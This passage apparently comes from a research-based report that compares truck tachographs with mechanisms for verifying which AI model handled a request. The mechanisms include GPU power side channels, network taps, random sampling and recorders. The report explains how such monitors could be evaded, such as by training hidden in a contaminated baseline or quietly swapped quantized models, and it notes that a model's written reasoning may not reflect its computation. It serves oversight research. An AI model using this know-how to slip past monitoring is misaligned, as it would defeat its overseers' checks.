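| How long old equipment stays in use | More than 15 years for some paper-chart devices | Trucks from before the 2000 model year are exempt; carriers have up to 60 days to replace a revoked device | Years for chips; sometimes only days for software |

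### Approving a few hosts and thousands of deployers

Type approval, which tests only a design, suits trucks because no authority could study every haulier's device in detail. AI hosting is much more concentrated. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, according to the University of Cambridge. A regulator could therefore examine each large host's serving system instead of a sample product.

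An approval would also go out of date quickly because hosts often update their serving software, so an approval given in January would be weak evidence about the software running in March.

The autonomy mode, by contrast, depends on the deployers. Ansari contrasts the four large suppliers in the September 2026 survey with the thousands of companies that build on their models. Approving the host's system would not cover the bank's approval switch, just as a compliant logging device did not stop a carrier from inventing a co-driver.

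Suppliers also build the same safeguard in different ways. Ansari's clearest example is filtering, which blocks harmful output. AWS sells it as a layer that customers configure, OpenAI offers a free service that the customer's software has to call separately, and Anthropic applies it on its own servers. An approval standard would have to cover all these designs.

Self-certification looks weak for AI too. Ansari considered how useful 20 mechanisms would be under domestic regulation, international agreements, industry self-regulation and marketplace rules. Self-regulation was "structurally blocked" for attested inference, hardware-backed certificates and zero-knowledge proofs, because all three need a trusted outsider to verify the evidence. This result depends partly on Ansari's definition of self-regulation, which excludes industry schemes with independent certifiers.

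The keys need as much scrutiny as the device. Complicit workshops were the tachograph's most serious weakness because their cards could change its settings. In attestation, the chip maker is in a similar position because it certifies every chip's key. A regulator would have far fewer chip makers to watch than workshops, but a failure at one could cast doubt on millions of records.

### A second source for a data centre

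Satellite positions improved the tachograph because they don't come from the motion sensor. A data centre does not move, but researchers have studied its electricity use, the bills it issues and the data it exchanges with the outside world as possible evidence.

An auditor can measure a GPU's electricity use by clamping a probe around its power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of one NVIDIA H200 running 17 open models and 25 other kinds of workload (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models left out of its training data. Because the auditor owns the probe, its readings don't depend on the operator's software, which reads the chip's built-in sensors and could report false values. But the auditor needs physical access, and probably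 a continuous presence on site.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe to check an operator's declaration. Kimpson first recorded the GPU's current while it was idle, while it read prompts and while it generated text. A monitor then flagged any current that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, although the GPU was active for only about half an hour of that time.

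The method depends on a baseline that contains only the permitted work. If the operator also trains a model while the verifier is recording that baseline, the monitor can later miss hidden training. Kimpson therefore recommends witnessing the baseline recordings and testing the monitor with known training runs. Tachograph calibration has a similar weakness.

Neither experiment would identify the model that handled the 14:03 payment. Gargiulo and Kulp sorted work into broad classes. An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the GPU did something undeclared. Kimpson's experiment used one small model, so it did not test whether the monitor could tell one model's answers from another's.

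Power readings also give only a rough estimate of how much computing a machine did, because the energy used per operation varies. Suppose a meter shows that computation used 1,000 joules, and a trillion operations can use from 5 to 10 joules. The machine then performed between 100 and 200 trillion operations. If the operator declared 100 trillion, the reading can't rule out up to 100 trillion more.

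Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this uncertainty on NVIDIA A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. In the worst case, a meter could not exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the machine could do at the declared numerical precision. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster, less precise number format. Real workloads may not reach this cautious upper limit, but the researchers found one that hid at least 0.41 times the machine's capacity at the declared precision.

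The limit fell to 0.059 under the strictest conditions, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work. The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place, which a power meter can't confirm.

Power readings from a whole building are even less specific. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers, relied on simulated data because they had no real measurements. Ansari's April 2026 survey points out that a building's power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate modelling. None of the four suppliers in the September survey reported energy use for individual requests, so the bank's regulator could not look up the energy used for the 14:03 payment.

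Cloud companies already keep billing records of which chips a customer used and for how long, along with power and network use. Ansari's main reservation is that each company's records cover only its own service and miss computers that customers own. The cloud company also writes these records itself, so, like a haulier's payroll or fuel receipts, they are useful for finding contradictions but are not independent.

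A network tap comes closest to providing an independent record of a single request. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit between a data centre's computers and the outside world and hash everything passing in either direction. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the operator could watch the connection to the verifier through an optical splitter to check that nothing else leaked.

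If the bank's host had such a device, the agent's request and the payment order would each have left a hash outside the host's control, so the host could not later claim that the model had given a different answer. But the hashes would not identify the weights. Someone would still have to rerun the request to do that, a step that Cankaya and colleagues leave to other researchers.

The proposed device is still a design, and a demonstration version would cost an estimated few months' pay for a small team of engineers. The site would also need physical monitoring so that no traffic could bypass the tap. The operator would have to keep all the original data for as long as the rules required, which conflicts with zero data retention.

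People are another source of evidence. Former drivers' accounts helped investigators after the Williamsburg crash. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They consider whistleblower programmes the most ready to use, but say these may not work, because success depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. However, they are writing about projects that use thousands of chips for months, while a misdirected payment might involve only one or two people who know about it.

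### What replaces the roadside stop?

Cankaya and colleagues' device would allow a kind of random inspection. The verifier would pick some of the stored hashes, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator has misreported a share p of its records, the chance that k random checks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false one. The total number of records makes almost no difference, so a very large host would not need many more checks than a small one.

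Random checks are much worse at finding a single false record. If only one of a million records is false, 3,200 checks have about a 0.3% chance of including it. After an incident, though, the regulator could demand the data behind the 14:03 hash instead of choosing at random.

These checks have an advantage over both roadside stops and the statistical tests that auditors run on AI services. With a tap, the verifier chooses which requests to check after the host has answered them, so the host can't know in advance which ones will be checked.

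Physical inspection would help show that nobody had removed or modified a data centre's chips, much as a seal does for a truck's motion sensor. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), suggest that inspectors share access to the data centre's cameras and jointly monitor the entrances that chips pass through. They think this would be feasible in less than two years, because data centres already have fences and cameras.

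An alarm from a power monitor would resemble the radio warnings from a smart tachograph. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but may have an innocent explanation.

None of this would show how the bank's approval switch was set. To find out, an inspector would have to examine the bank's own systems, much as Dutch inspectors increasingly carry out checks at hauliers' premises.

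### When records are missing

A logging device detects when a truck moves without a driver logged in, because it still receives engine data. An AI service has no equivalent unless a network tap or another company's system captures the request. The law could instead penalize missing records. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

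Italy's experience supports a strict rule on missing records, because a low fine gave hauliers a reason to have none. But a bank that deleted its logs on schedule to protect customers has not refused to cooperate. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. It acknowledges that zero retention may make a full investigation impossible, and suggests offering it only to carefully selected customers. A presumption against the record keeper would be fairer if the law first specified what to keep and for how long.

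### Who would falsify the record?

A host that secretly serves a cheaper model saves money on every request, much as a haulier gains from every extra hour of driving. The bank, however, has little to gain from a false log until something goes wrong.

In a September survey, Ansari examined how well the 20 mechanisms would withstand four kinds of adversary: developers, deployers, users and people who retrain a model, each with low, medium or high capability. "Deployer" here includes a company that runs the model, so the bank and its host both count as deployers. The table shows how many of the mechanisms Ansari rated adequate.

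| Adversary's capability | Against a dishonest user | Against a dishonest deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

Attested inference and signed tool calls are the two mechanisms adequate against a deployer of medium capability. Against a state, these two and limits on how many requests a customer can send are only partly adequate, and the other 17 mechanisms are inadequate. Most of those 17 depend on a commercial platform to measure, filter or block requests, which a state can avoid by running models on its own computers.

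Retraining can remove safeguards that are part of a model's weights, while controls on the platform may survive. Ansari concludes that the most useful defences identify or test the model that is running, which is also what the bank's regulator needs.

One researcher made these judgements, and the survey's second rater did not check them. The researcher assumed that companies would finish incomplete products, so the count for deployers of medium capability includes attested inference even though none of the four suppliers offered it through an API.

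Tachographs only have to resist tampering by hauliers and their workshops, and nobody expects a government to falsify a truck's driving time. AI records may have to resist tampering by governments, because a government may hold the evidence, as the Pentagon did after the Minab strike.

### Old chips and vanished models

Old equipment is a problem in both trucks and data centres. The EU eventually set deadlines for replacing older tachographs in international transport. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post, warns that the more chips manufacturers produce without governance features, the harder it becomes to replace or retrofit them. Baker and colleagues agree that insecure chips may need replacing, but think that some network taps and sensors could work with existing chips.

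An inspector can take an old tachograph out of a truck, but a version of an AI model can disappear before anyone investigates it. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, points out that suppliers change weights and routing without notice, so running an agent again amounts to a new experiment. A bank's regulator investigating a payment may find that the host no longer runs the model that ordered it.

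### The case against the comparison

A tachograph records a few quantities that change in predictable ways: speed, distance, the driver's activity and, in newer devices, position. An inspector who knows what a truck was doing at 14:00 and 14:10 can therefore estimate what it was doing at 14:03. An AI system's prompt, tools, temperature and permissions can change with every request, and successive requests may go to different models, so records of the requests before and after a given request may not show how that one was handled.

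AI models also lack an equivalent of a truck's odometer. Inspectors catch many false truck records by checking them against the distance the truck must have driven between two places. A false record of which model ran may not contradict the model's output, because two different models can write the same payment order. Counters on the chip would be the nearest equivalent, but they can't tell two versions of a model apart.

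The third difference is who designs the recorder. A haulier buys a tachograph from a manufacturer that has to satisfy an authority, whereas an AI host may write its own serving software and logs, and may even design the chips. The US vendors accused of editing drivers' hours are a closer parallel to the AI host.

These are good reasons not to copy the device, but they matter less for an agent's actions, which often leave traces elsewhere. Just as a toll operator can tell whether a truck passed, the supplier's bank can tell whether the money arrived, but its records can't identify the model.

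### Flight recorders for robots and AI

Researchers who propose recorders for robots and AI have usually modeled them on aircraft recorders. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka argued that every robot and autonomous system should continuously record its sensor data and relevant internal states. They considered this essential for finding out why a robot caused an accident and who was responsible, and doubted that the public would trust robots without a recorder. Winfield described the proposal as covering "all robots (and AIs)" in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021).

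*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical care robot that fails to call for help when an elderly woman collapses. Without a recorder, her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out what happened. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case were in a similar position until they recovered the car's computer.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) went further, claiming that a record of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover "exactly why" it made a wrong decision. That may be true of a robot that follows explicit rules, but it is too optimistic for a language model. Ansari notes that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its answer.

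*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), a later draft standard, specifies the recorder in detail. Data can flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording doesn't affect the robot's behaviour. The draft mentions road haulage as one of the largest users of data loggers outside aviation, but takes its main idea from aircraft.

The draft would not protect a record from a dishonest keeper. Each entry has a checksum, a short value calculated from its contents, which reveals accidental damage, but anyone who altered an entry could calculate a new checksum to match. The robot's version number is optional, and the recorder overwrites its oldest entries when it runs out of space.

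*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) also cites flight recorders, but the record it proposes is closer to the paperwork for type approval. Before approving a high-risk system, an authority would receive test results, security statements and monitoring plans in a file that nobody could later rewrite. An investigator could use this file to establish what the authority knew when it approved the bank's agent, but not what the agent did at 14:03.

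### Finance, medicines and aviation

Ansari looks for precedents in three other fields because nuclear-style inspection suits a few large sites, while AI services handle huge numbers of small requests. Controls on money laundering are the closest match. Banks in more than 200 jurisdictions identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, which suggests AI hosts could do something similar on a large scale. Regulators have adjusted the reporting thresholds over time. They also needed international coordination, because money moves wherever the rules are weakest.

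Drug regulators find problems after release by collecting reports of side effects from medicines in ordinary use. Most of these are minor, and regulators look for the rare serious ones. Because a regulator can run the reporting system itself, it depends less on the company's honesty. Under a similar system for AI, the unpaid supplier could report the missing money without waiting for the bank to report it.

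Ansari takes from aviation the separation of airlines, regulators and accident investigators, and the idea that reporting a failure should not automatically create liability. US trucking already separates investigators from regulators. The NTSB investigated the Williamsburg crash, and FMCSA fined the carrier. Ansari concludes that none of the three fields matches AI exactly.

The protection from liability would be hard to adopt in the bank's case. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues explain that information collected in major air accident investigations may be used only to improve safety, not to punish people or support legal claims. This encourages witnesses to be honest. But the bank's regulator wants to know who was responsible, and the supplier wants to be paid.

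### The case for the comparison

Truck records, unlike air accident investigations, have always been used to catch and punish offenders, so their designers had to assume that the record keeper might cheat. Designers of AI records need to make the same assumption, because some resellers already appear to have sold cheap models under the names of expensive ones.

Competition can spread cheating among AI hosts, as it can among hauliers and the vendors of their logging devices. A host that runs a model at full precision pays more for computing than a rival that secretly runs a quantized copy. If customers can't tell the difference, the honest host has to accept a lower profit or charge a higher price.
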